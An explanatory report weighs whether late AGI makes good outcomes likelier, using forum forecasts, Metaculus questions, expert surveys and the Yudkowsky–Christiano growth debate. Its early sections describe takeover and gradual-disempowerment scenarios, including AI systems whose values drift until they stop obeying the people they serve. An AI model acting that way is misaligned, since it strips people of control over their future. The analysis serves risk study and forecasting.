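# Whether long AGI timelines make good outcomes more likely, and why most long-timeline futures may still end badly

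## The two claims, and the outcomes and dates they concern

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can carry on technological development, including research on AI itself, without essential human input. People who study its risks disagree about when it will arrive and whether humanity will keep control of its own future afterwards. If AGI is decades away, there is more time to learn how to build it safely and to prepare governments for it, but also more time for a war, a pandemic or a slow loss of human influence.

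The first claim is that most good outcomes involve long timelines, so if things go well for humanity, AGI probably arrived late. The second is that most long timelines end badly, so if AGI arrives late, things probably still go wrong. The two claims are compatible, but whether either is true depends heavily on what counts as late and what counts as bad.

### Three intervals that the word "timeline" can blur

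The definition of AGI given above is close to the one Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, uses in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead dates its scenarios by when AI research and development is fully automated. The forum essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI as AI that changes the world on a very large scale, in the same sort of way humanity has. Forecasts that use different definitions can differ by years, even when the forecasters agree about the technology.

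Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want, or what is good for them. For superintelligence, Nesov means pursuing what is good for people, because instructions from weaker, unreliable beings are a poor guide for a much stronger one.

A timeline is the time from now until AGI, and a long timeline is one that ends in about 2040 or later. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be fast or slow whatever the timeline was. A third period is the time until humans lose control, if they ever do. If AGI arrives in 2028, superintelligence in 2030, and humans lose control in 2065, the timeline is short and the takeoff is fast. Humans would still be in control in 2050, so someone living then might well think that the pessimists had been wrong.

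Nesov (2025) uses "short AI takeoff timelines" in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* to mean that few years remain before takeoff begins, though the phrase could also be read to mean that takeoff itself will be brief. In a reply, David Manheim points out that superintelligence could be far off even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and that aligning that AGI would not necessarily remove the danger from superintelligence.

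How long takeoff will last is disputed. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar view. It notes that in many domains AI went from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and argues that the smaller distance from expert to beyond the top geniuses should take less time, as it roughly did in chess and Go. The essay's median forecast has superhuman AI arriving before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Nesov gives more weight to a longer takeoff, because he thinks the first AGIs might hold superintelligence back, perhaps for decades, until somebody knows how to align it.

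A fast takeoff also makes it easier for a single company or government to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

The last interval can be almost nothing or very long. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against the will of the people they were supposed to serve, and this could happen early. Gradual disempowerment is slower. Humans lose influence step by step as institutions stop depending on them, without any AI seizing power. The LessWrong thread *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* describes one way this could happen. Human labour loses most of its value, and people retire and hand real power to AI systems while keeping their titles. The systems serve willingly at first, but their values drift and at some point they stop obeying. The thread places this years or decades after the first AGI, whereas similar changes might once have taken centuries. None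 of these steps requires superintelligence, so humans can lose control before takeoff is over.

### Eutopia, disempowerment and extinction

Nesov distinguishes three outcomes in *Levels of Doom* (2025), including extinction and eutopia. He defines eutopia as a future in which biological humans receive the resources and freedom to grow into far more capable beings, if they choose to and under their own direction. There is no hard ceiling on how much they can matter in the long run, and those who prefer to remain ordinary humans also keep a reasonable share. A future in which AI systems let some people become more powerful, but only in ornamental roles, does not qualify.

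Permanent disempowerment lies between the two. Humanity survives but can never again decide its future or gain more than a small share of resources. The loss is easy to underrate because daily life might be excellent. A superintelligence with even slight goodwill towards humanity could keep people healthy, safe and free of want using a minute fraction of the resources it controls. Nesov objects that humanity would lose the rest. He estimates that Earth-originating civilisation could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and a disempowered humanity would permanently hold only a sliver of their matter. With so little to compute on, its members could never grow to the level of the strongest AIs, and its civilisation would have to shrink or end sooner as the universe runs down.

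In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov argues that people could keep agency over their own choices even in permanent disempowerment. In his view, a being that can predict a person's decisions, or carry them out for her, does not take them away, any more than the laws of physics do. A reader of the essay doubted this because people who defer to AI all day may never develop the skill of choosing.

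Readers classify the middle outcome in opposite ways. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example. A commenter on the paper's forum post objected that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures, one in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well and are generally treated well, and another in which they live in permanent poverty and oppression. The commenter called the first "OK" and more or less the default result of AI.

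This is partly a disagreement about values, which no forecast will settle. It also affects which objections answer which arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, usually frames his case around extinction. Nesov observes that much of this case still holds if AI systems care about humanity just enough to preserve it, so an objection that only shows why AI might spare us doesn't address disempowerment. But someone who sees nothing wrong with comfortable disempowerment won't be alarmed by the part of the case that still holds.

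For both claims, a good outcome is one in which humanity neither dies out nor ends up permanently disempowered. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which includes permanent disempowerment. This bar for a good outcome is lower than Nesov's eutopia and much lower than the "truly great future" in Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome post-AGI?*. A democratic, quarrelsome, moderately prosperous civilisation that still governs itself would count as a good outcome.

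### The claims, and the people who hold parts of them

Stated as probabilities, the claims are these:

- Most good outcomes lie in long timelines: given that the outcome is good, the chance that AGI arrived in about 2040 or later is above one half.
- Most long timelines end badly: given that AGI arrives in about 2040 or later, the chance of a good outcome is below one half.

Neither has a canonical statement, and the pair is a composite of things that different people argue separately.

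The closest published argument to the claim that good outcomes lie mostly in long timelines is a note from Forethought. Forethought argues that humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover on longer timelines, because the field of AI safety will have grown, society will know more, and takeoff will probably be slower. But the note deliberately leaves out how likely each timeline is, which we would need to know to say where most good outcomes lie. It also treats avoiding takeover as only part of a good future. Nesov argues that if humanity waited as little as 1,000 years to build AGI, it might keep far more of the reachable universe than AGIs built within ten years would leave it. This is a reason to want AGI to come late, but Nesov doesn't estimate how often late AGI goes well.

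More writers have contributed to the pessimistic claim, though most of them address something slightly different. Dung's argument comes close, because its deadline is 2100 and its premises do not require AGI to come early, only that dangerous systems become possible at some point this century and that incentives and coordination failures lead somebody to build them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* presents the gradual loss of human power as the baseline even if developers learn to align AI to its users, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues against people who expect society to muddle through a decentralised and orderly takeoff. Both concern what happens after AGI, so they bear on long timelines only insofar as the same mechanisms would operate whenever AGI arrived, which is plausible but needs its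 own argument. Nesov's view that disempowerment is the default outcome is explicitly about AGI that arrives soon, on the present course of development, so it does not automatically apply to AGI that arrives in 2045.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, dispute the view that the path to a good future is narrow and that small errors lead to permanent catastrophe. They argue that market economies under democratic government have repeatedly survived crises that observers expected to be fatal, and that writers on the far future underestimate the institutions responsible. If they are right, long timelines might end well more often than not, but the claim that good outcomes are concentrated in long timelines could still be true.

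### Why both can be true

Some invented numbers illustrate the relation. Suppose that 30% of possible futures have long timelines and 70% have short ones, with the following outcomes.

| | Long timelines (30% of futures) | Short timelines (70% of futures) |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 15% | 2% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 60% | 58% |
| Extinction | 25% | 40% |

Long-timeline futures that end well make up 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of all futures, and short-timeline futures that end well make up 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4%. Long timelines therefore account for 76% of good outcomes (4.5 out of 5.9), even though 85% of long-timeline futures end badly.

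In general, most good outcomes lie in long timelines when

P(long) × P(good given long) > P(short) × P(good given short).

Equivalently, the ratio of P(good given long) to P(good given short) must exceed the ratio of P(short) to P(long). If short timelines have a 70% probability and long ones 30%, long timelines must be more than about 2.33 times as likely to end well as short ones. The pessimistic claim requires only that P(good given long) be below 50%. If short timelines go well 2% of the time, both conditions hold for any P(good given long) between about 4.7% and 50%.

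The condition also shows how the claim about good outcomes can fail when long timelines are rare, even if late AGI is much safer. Suppose the chances of a good outcome are still 15% for late AGI and 2% for early AGI, but only 10% of futures have long timelines. Late AGI is still seven and a half times as likely to end well, but only about 45% of good outcomes have long timelines.

Suppose that the commenter who finds comfortable disempowerment acceptable is right, and that all the disempowerment in the table is of the comfortable kind. Then 75% of long timelines and 60% of short ones end well. Because short timelines are more common, they also account for about 65% of the good outcomes. Both claims are now false, although nothing that happens in any of the futures has changed, so two people can agree on every event and still disagree about both claims.

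### Late AGI and good outcomes may share a cause

Even if 15% of long-timeline futures and 2% of short-timeline futures turned out well, that would not show that delaying AGI makes a good outcome more likely. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether humanity is good at coordinating, and that 20% of futures with good coordination turn out well, whatever the date of AGI, while no others do. Suppose also that coordinated societies, which tend to be slower and more careful, account for 75% of long-timeline futures and 10% of short-timeline ones. These assumptions yield exactly 15% and 2%, even though delay itself has no effect. If an earthquake destroyed the main chip factories and pushed AGI back ten years in an uncoordinated society, that society would be no safer.

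Statisticians would call this selection rather than causation. Real cases probably mix the two. Some of Forethought's reasons are causal, since extra years allow research to accumulate and safety organisations to grow. Its point about takeoff is at least partly selection. If each improvement in AI is harder or more expensive to obtain, AGI comes later and takeoff is also slower, and the slower takeoff gives institutions time to respond. *My AI Opinions* lists shortages of computing power and limits of current methods among the possible causes of late AGI, and notes that they might instead appear after AGI and lengthen the next stage. A law that delayed AGI by ten years would not make the underlying research harder, so there is no reason to assume that it would also slow takeoff.

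Political will raises the same problem. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher on AI risk, compares five plans for handling misaligned AI. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7%, where strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a controlled takeoff, to 75%, where almost nobody makes an effort. The difference of 68 percentage points can't be credited to the ten years alone, because a world able to arrange such a slowdown would also spend more on safety and use the results more carefully, and the estimates do not separate these effects. Nesov makes a related point about a pause, meaning a deliberate, enforced halt to the development of more capable AI. Besides providing time, success in arranging one would be strong evidence that humanity could handle the other dangers it creates for itself, such as engineered pandemics.

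A common cause can also delay AGI while making a good outcome less likely. A major war, for example, might delay AGI by wrecking supply chains and leave behind a world less fit to manage it. Waiting also adds state risk, the danger that accumulates with every year spent in a vulnerable condition. Transition risk arises once, in passing from one condition to another, and the main example is creating superintelligence. A delay helps if it lowers transition risk by more than it adds in state risk. The reason for the delay matters a great deal because slow scientific progress, a treaty and a war could all delay AGI to the same date but leave the world in very different conditions when it arrives.

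### When forecasters expect AGI

The last number in the calculation is the share of futures with long timelines, and forecasters differ widely on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AGI soon. He gives transformative AI, roughly AI that causes changes on the scale of a civilisation, a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. That still leaves 24% for 2037 and later. His 10th to 90th percentile range for superintelligence is 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's is 2028 to 2165.

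A commenter on the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* thought most acquaintances with "reasonably short timelines" would pick 2032 to 2037 as the most likely period.

Others expect a longer wait. In an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the author gives a median of about twenty years until AI can do all remote work, and says most people in the world would consider even this aggressive. The author adds that people in the industry typically expect much faster progress than outside observers do. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might need only two or three more years to surpass almost all humans at almost everything, while the economist William Nordhaus still believed that more than 100 years might remain.

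These differences change how much more likely long timelines must be to end well than short ones for most good outcomes to lie in long timelines. On Kokotajlo's numbers, they must be a little over three times as likely, and somewhat more than that if long timelines start at 2040 rather than 2037. The Epoch AI essay's median of about twenty years for the automation of all remote work falls after 2040. If that automation is a fair stand-in for AGI, then by that estimate more than half of futures have long timelines, and most good outcomes would lie in them even if a late AGI were no safer than an early one.

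## Forecasts of catastrophe by the date AGI arrives

Many people have forecast when AGI will arrive, but few have estimated how likely a good outcome is for each arrival date. Most people who estimate the risk from AI give a single figure for all dates.

In September 2022, Eli Lifland, now Kokotajlo's colleague, asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to estimate, for each of five periods, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived then (elifland, 2022, *Forecasting thread*). He knew of no earlier survey on how the risk varies with AGI's arrival date.

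### What forum users thought in 2022

The answers show what one small community believed at the time. Between 40 and 43 accounts answered each question. Anyone who found the thread could take part, and readers of these two forums worry about AI much more than most people do. Lifland didn't define AGI, and the thread shows no reply to a reader who asked which definition he was using. Kokotajlo voted twice because he thought the copies on the two forums were separate polls, and another forecaster seems to have voted twice under two versions of one name. Removing the duplicate votes changes no median by more than three percentage points.

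The table gives the median of all listed answers, along with six individual forecasts of the chance of catastrophe.

| | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 87% | about 75% | 65% | 46% | 34% |
| Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Habryka | 92% | 92% | 89% | 87% | no answer |
| Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
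| Katja Grace | no answer | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| sbowman | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% |

Of the 39 accounts that gave forecasts for AGI arriving both in 2025–2030 and after 2060, 37 gave a lower risk of catastrophe for the later period. The exceptions were sbowman, whose estimate rose from 18% to 45%, and matthew.vandermerwe, whose rose from 36% to 63%. Neither gave a reason in the thread.

People disagreed much more about how quickly the risk falls. Kokotajlo's estimate drops from 90% for AGI in 2025–2030 to 50% for 2040–2060, while Habryka's drops only from 92% to 87%. But Habryka's small drop raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than half, from 8% to 13%. Lifland's estimate of the risk falls by twice as many points over the same span, from 60% to 50%, but this raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only a quarter, from 40% to 50%. For very pessimistic forecasters,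 a difference of a few points can therefore make late AGI look much better than early AGI. For optimists like Grace, who leads a series of surveys of AI researchers discussed below, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is already so high that it can't rise much. Her estimate goes from 88% to 92%.

### Three ways to succeed, and what time does for each

Lifland was one of the few who explained their numbers. He put the overall chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 50%, called his answer exploratory, and divided the other 50% into three routes to success.

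In the first route, assigned a 10% probability, aligning AI turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense safety efforts are enough. Timelines hardly matter in this case, though short ones might make a good outcome slightly less likely.

In the second route, which accounts for 20%, researchers solve alignment mainly through hard technical work, with little help from governments or from coordination between developers, and probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs in aligning stronger ones. Lifland guessed that time matters most on this route, since it allows more research and lets the field of AI safety grow. But he noted that under some assumptions a longer timeline could mean *less* time with strong systems. For example, if AGI required one missing idea and computing power kept growing until someone found it, very strong systems could replace weak ones almost at once. Twenty extra years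 of research on weak systems might then be less useful than two years with systems close to the dangerous ones.

The last route, also worth 20%, combines technical work with strong governance. Developers slow down and spend a long time with systems that are capable enough to study and to help with alignment, but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Lifland was unsure whether longer timelines help or hurt here, but on balance he thought the effect was slightly positive. The companies or countries in the lead twenty years from now might not care about alignment at all, and coordinating with them would be harder. But a later AGI probably comes after more warning shots, which are accidents bad enough to frighten people into acting but not irreversible. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* adds another reason for optimism: governments and companies will have had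 years to get used to weaker AI.

He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", and his forecasts fall by only five points from each period to the next. He described them as a very rough translation of these intuitions, so the even steps don't reflect a measured trend.

When asked, Lifland said he did not mean that the arrival of a misaligned AGI would always cause an existential catastrophe, since the first one might be too weak. But he thought humanity very likely has to solve alignment eventually, because it needs powerful aligned AIs to reach its potential. On this view, a civilisation that governed itself for a million years without ever building aligned AI might have suffered an existential catastrophe, though it would count as a success by the opening section's standard for a good outcome. His risk estimates may therefore be somewhat too high for this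 report's purpose.

### Where the good outcomes fall

Lifland also estimated when AGI would arrive, which makes his the only forecast in the thread that supports the whole calculation.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Chance of catastrophe | Arrival in this period and no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.35% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 3.2% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 12.6% |
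| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 20.9% |

The last column adds up to 49.55%, of which 33.4 points come after 2040, so 67% of good outcomes have long timelines. But 63% of *all* the futures in Lifland's forecast have long timelines, and the good ones are only slightly more likely than the rest to have them. On these numbers, the claim that most good outcomes involve late AGI is true mostly because Lifland expected AGI to be late. It would still be true if he had thought late AGI somewhat more dangerous than early AGI.

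His dates are four years old, and many forecasters now expect AGI sooner. Suppose someone gives 50% to AGI in 2025–2030, 35% to 2030–2040, 10% to 2040–2060 and 5% to anything later. These weights are invented, but people who expect AGI soon might hold similar ones. With the medians from the thread, the chances that AGI arrives in each period and the outcome is good are 12.5%, 12.25%, 5.4% and 3.3%. Only about 26% of good outcomes now come from AGI after 2040. AGI after 2040 still has a 58% chance of avoiding catastrophe, twice the 29% for earlier AGI, but it is so unlikely on these weights that it would have to be 5.7 times as likely to end well to account for half of good outcomes.

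The next table shows the share of good outcomes in which AGI arrives after 2040, for each combination of the two sets of risks and the two sets of dates.

| | Lifland's arrival dates | Nearer, invented arrival dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's risks | 67% | 18% |
| Median risks | 76% | 26% |

Replacing Lifland's gentle decline in risk with the much steeper one in the medians raises the share of good outcomes that come after 2040 by eight or nine points, while switching to the nearer dates lowers it by about fifty. With the nearer dates, only 35% of good outcomes come after 2040 even under Kokotajlo's 2022 risk estimates, which make late AGI five times as likely to go well as AGI in 2025–2030. Within this range of opinion, whether good outcomes lie mostly in long timelines depends far more on when AGI is likely to arrive than on how much safer a delay would make it.

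### Most of these forecasters expected late AGI to go well

The forecasts give less support to the claim that most long timelines end badly. The median forecast of catastrophe was 46% for AGI in 2040–2060 and 34% for AGI after 2060. Only 11 of 41 answers for the first period and 5 of 42 for the second were above 50%. Lifland's own average over the two periods is 47%. Excess optimism doesn't obviously explain these figures, since the respondents had chosen to spend time on a forum thread about existential catastrophe and gave very high figures for early AGI.

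The claim could still be true, because the forecasts leave out some bad outcomes. Lifland asked only about catastrophes that AI causes, which excludes a war or an engineered pandemic that ruins humanity's prospects. The answers also exclude futures in which civilisation collapses before anybody builds AGI, and some forecasters may have considered a comfortable but permanent disempowerment acceptable. For AGI in 2040–2060, these omissions would have to add only a little over four percentage points of risk to make a bad outcome more likely than a good one. For AGI after 2060, they would have to add more than 16, which is a lot of risk to come from outside the main danger the forecasters had in mind.

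Habryka, who gave 87%, held the pessimistic claim firmly and still thought that late AGI improves the odds of a good outcome, a minority position even among these forecasters.

### Newer forecasts that depend on the date

In October 2022 Kokotajlo reported in the thread that the question had moved to Metaculus, a site that collects and scores forecasts. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) uses almost the same periods. In November 2025 it showed a 50% existential risk if AGI arrives before 2030, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% in 2040–2059 and 15% in 2060–2099.

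These probabilities of catastrophe are much lower than the forum medians, but they also fall the later AGI arrives. Combined with Lifland's arrival dates, they imply that AGI arrives after 2040 in 68% of good outcomes. With the nearer, invented dates, the share is only 20%. Both results are similar to those in the table above. These forecasts contradict the pessimistic claim more strongly, since they give late AGI about an 84% or 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The risk also barely falls after 2040, so these forecasters seem to expect most of the benefit of extra time by then.

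There are two reasons not to rely heavily on these forecasts. The question is due to resolve in January 2125, so most people forecasting today will never learn their scores, and no one would be left to receive a score after an extinction. Someone who cares about a good score therefore has little reason to report a high risk. Each of the five forecasts also assumes a different arrival date for AGI, so at most one can ever be compared with what happened.

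Other recent forecasts use different conditions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040. This estimate is relevant to how fast change might damage institutions. But it is conditional on the speed of progress, so it doesn't distinguish AGI in 2030 from AGI in 2045 followed by an equally fast takeoff.

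### What AI researchers say

The people who answered on the two forums and on Metaculus had sought out the subject. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a broader source, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team invites every researcher it can reach who has published in certain leading AI venues, doesn't mention risk in the invitation, and pays participants.

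The best-known question asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper also reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a slightly reworded version. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The changed wording and the two years between the surveys are among the possible causes of the gap, but the paper suggests that much of it probably arose because the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. The forum users of 2022 had selected themselves in much the same way.

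The latest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a response, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, and takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers pointed out that some respondents may have given low answers because they assume governments will ban or restrict the technology in time.

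Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the survey question favours the idea of an existential threat. Grace's partial answer is that respondents who said they had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% in 2023, so people with a prior interest in the danger did not produce that result. This addresses the worry about who responds, but it doesn't show that people who had barely considered the matter could give a meaningful probability. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

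None of the survey's questions about catastrophe separates early AGI from late. One of the main question's three versions covers the next hundred years, but that limit applies to the catastrophe, not to the arrival of AGI. In another question, which Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* quotes for use in a prediction market, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist", with no date given, and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

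The survey also contains a separate forecast of dates, and combining the two forecasts limits how high the risk in long-timeline futures can be. Portfolio reports that respondents in the 2024 round gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. This means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a more demanding standard than AGI as defined here. Suppose a researcher accepts that forecast and the median estimate of total risk, 10%. Even if every catastrophe fell in the half of futures where machine intelligence arrives after 2042, the risk in those futures would be 10 out of 50, or 20%. With a total risk of 25%, higher than about three quarters of respondents gave, it would be at most 50%. So a researcher with anything like these views cannot consistently believe that most long timelines end badly, however the risk varies with the date. These limits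 are rough, because the two medians may not come from the same people, and a respondent might not count a comfortable loss of power as "severe disempowerment".

By the same arithmetic, 44% of good outcomes would come after 2042 if all the catastrophes did too, and 56% would if all the catastrophes came earlier. When the total risk is this low, good outcomes are spread over the dates much as AGI itself is. The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for machine intelligence, although the two descriptions sound alike. With those dates, most good outcomes would almost automatically have long timelines.

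Respondents in 2024 also said which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. These preferences aren't forecasts about AGI in 2045, and a researcher might want faster progress for the sake of medicine while accepting more risk. Still, the people who publish most of the research showed no agreement like that among the forum users, where 37 of 39 accounts thought AGI after 2060 would be safer than AGI before 2030.

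## AGI that comes late because research is slow or hard

The slower pace that some AI researchers want could come about without anyone choosing it, because money runs short or the remaining problems are harder than the industry expects. With no treaty restraining them, companies and governments would still build AGI as soon as they could, but that might not be until 2045 or 2070. Whether this is better than AGI in 2030 depends on whether the extra decades help safety research more than they help efforts to make AI more capable.

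### Research that has to happen in order

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that slower growth helps safety research relative to capability research. "FAI" is short for friendly AI, his term at the time for what most researchers now call aligned AI. He thought humanity would most likely fail for lack of a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI can keep rewriting itself without losing its original goals. He expected this theory to need a long series of insights that had to come in order, each building on the last. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to assemble from pieces that many teams develop separately, and more likely to benefit from raw computing power. A fast-growing economy pays for more teams and more computers, which helps capability research more than safety research. He therefore preferred a world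 where unfriendly AI would arrive by default in 2055 to one where it would arrive in 2035.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI takes 1,000 units of work, which any number of people can share, while a theory of safety takes 30 years however many people work on it. If the world does 20 units of AGI work a year, AGI takes 50 years and the theory is ready 20 years early. At 50 units a year, AGI takes 20 years and the theory is ten years late. The theory is ready first only if the world does less than about 33 units a year, and hiring more safety researchers doesn't change that threshold.

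Yudkowsky came close to claiming that good outcomes lie mostly in long timelines. He wrote, half in jest, that he should look for investments that pay off in an endless recession, because such recessions would account for most of the "surviving Everett branches", meaning most of the possible histories in which humanity is still alive. But he didn't expect slow worlds to be safe. In the comments on his post, he said that he would welcome 80 years but still wouldn't relax, because he saw no obvious point at which there would be enough time. He didn't propose deliberately slowing the economy, since the effect would be very small and many ways of doing it would be risky.

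Wei Dai, another regular on the forum, gave an example that doesn't need the assumption about sequence. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world currently does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, safety researchers have done only about 100 of their 2,000 units when it arrives, because they always do a tenth as much work as the researchers building unfriendly AI. Slow growth only adds about 65 years in which something might change that ratio. Dai thought growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, but not by enough to make up for the lost time. The civilisation in his example fails at either speed unless the ratio changes, so the example supports the pessimistic claim about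 long timelines as much as it supports slow growth.

### How likely the argument is to hold

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the argument needs five things to be true at once:

- Whether AI is friendly is the most important influence on future welfare.
- AI of this kind will arrive quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on whether a theory of stable goals exists in time.
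- What makes this theory harder than unfriendly AI is mainly that the work has to happen in sequence.
- A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how far AI work is split among people working in parallel.

Christiano didn't see how anyone could give any of these a probability above one half, and he put all five together at less than 1%. Yudkowsky gave the first odds of between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favor, and said the second was irrelevant because his argument has no deadline. He treated the third and fourth as a single question, with odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and gave the last 10 to 1 or better. If each estimate assumes the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a probability of between 50% and 66%.

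Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of an "unpacking fallacy", which makes an event look improbable by dividing one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. He thought the same method could make even the Moon landing look improbable. The fallacy explains only part of the gap between their estimates. Five steps with a probability of one half each give about 3%, and three steps give 12.5%, which is still far below Yudkowsky's range. The two men mostly disagreed about how likely the steps are. In particular, Christiano doubted that safety consists of a fixed set of theoretical problems that are the same ones that look important today.

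Christiano also argued that growth helps because it speeds up nearly everything people are trying to do, including education, science and better government, but speeds up wars and accidents by less. A richer world should therefore reach any given technology after fewer wars, with better-educated people in charge. When Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example, Christiano suggested that someone deciding whether to run a dangerous AI might be more likely to wait. Yudkowsky objected that faster growth would also bring this person to the decision after fewer years of thought. He thought it fairer to ask whether humanity would be in a better position if it had reached the economic level of 2013 in 2003. That is hard to say, and both Yudkowsky and Dai said the debate had made them less sure of a conclusion they had first thought obvious.

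Katja Grace objected to the mechanism itself. If the economy grows while the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side, so growth should favour work that is hard to divide. This can reverse the result of the invented example. If capability work rises from 20 to 50 units a year because everybody is two and a half times as productive, safety researchers need 12 years instead of 30 and finish eight years before AGI. They would still finish in time if their own productivity rose to only one and a half times its original level. But if the extra capability work comes from hiring more people and buying more computers, safety still takes 30 years and Yudkowsky's conclusion stands.

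A commenter, Kawoomba, pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of growth. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but greatly speed up research on technology with both civilian and military uses. Yudkowsky agreed with the general point. Another reader thought that high growth and complete peace would be much better than low growth and war, because a nation at war is less likely than a company to be satisfied with AI that is only a useful tool. An economic slump is therefore weak evidence that AGI will come late, and even weaker evidence that a late AGI will be safe.

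### Waiting for missing ideas

AGI might also come late in a rich and peaceful world, because nobody yet understands intelligence well enough. Alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defends this view in his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He expects the first AGI to combine a set of major ideas about intelligence, comparable to search or to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. He thinks, without great confidence, that some of these ideas are still missing. In his view, such ideas come mostly from a few exceptional thinkers, and many depend on earlier ideas, so hiring more researchers does little to speed up their discovery.

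Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued that humanity was rapidly trying amounts of computation that might be enough for AGI, because the computing power spent on machine learning was growing about four times as fast as in most of the field's history. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument works only if people are increasing every input that AGI requires, and that the number of original thinkers about intelligence was growing far more slowly than the number of chips.

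He also argued that people were wrong to assume that a language model that writes correctly about an abstract branch of mathematics could adapt its ideas to a new problem, as a person who wrote the same thing could. Language models, he said, need far more data than people do and perform best on short tasks that are easy to score and come with many examples. This part of his case has weakened, because the models of 2026 handle much longer tasks than the models he was writing about, though the tasks they do best are often still easy to score.

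Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years, and a 40% to 45% chance of arriving in the following 45 or so. His median was about 2075, with a long tail beyond it, though he stressed that these numbers were guesses. Counted from 2023, the first period ends between 2033 and 2038, which leaves at least 90% for later dates. Even at 10%, early AGI would have to be nine times as likely to end well as late AGI to account for half of good outcomes. Benson-Tilsen thinks that everyone dies if AGI comes within five years, because no current idea gives good reason to expect an aligned one. On his view, then, almost all good outcomes come from long timelines. How many long timelines end well depends on what people do in the decades before AGI.

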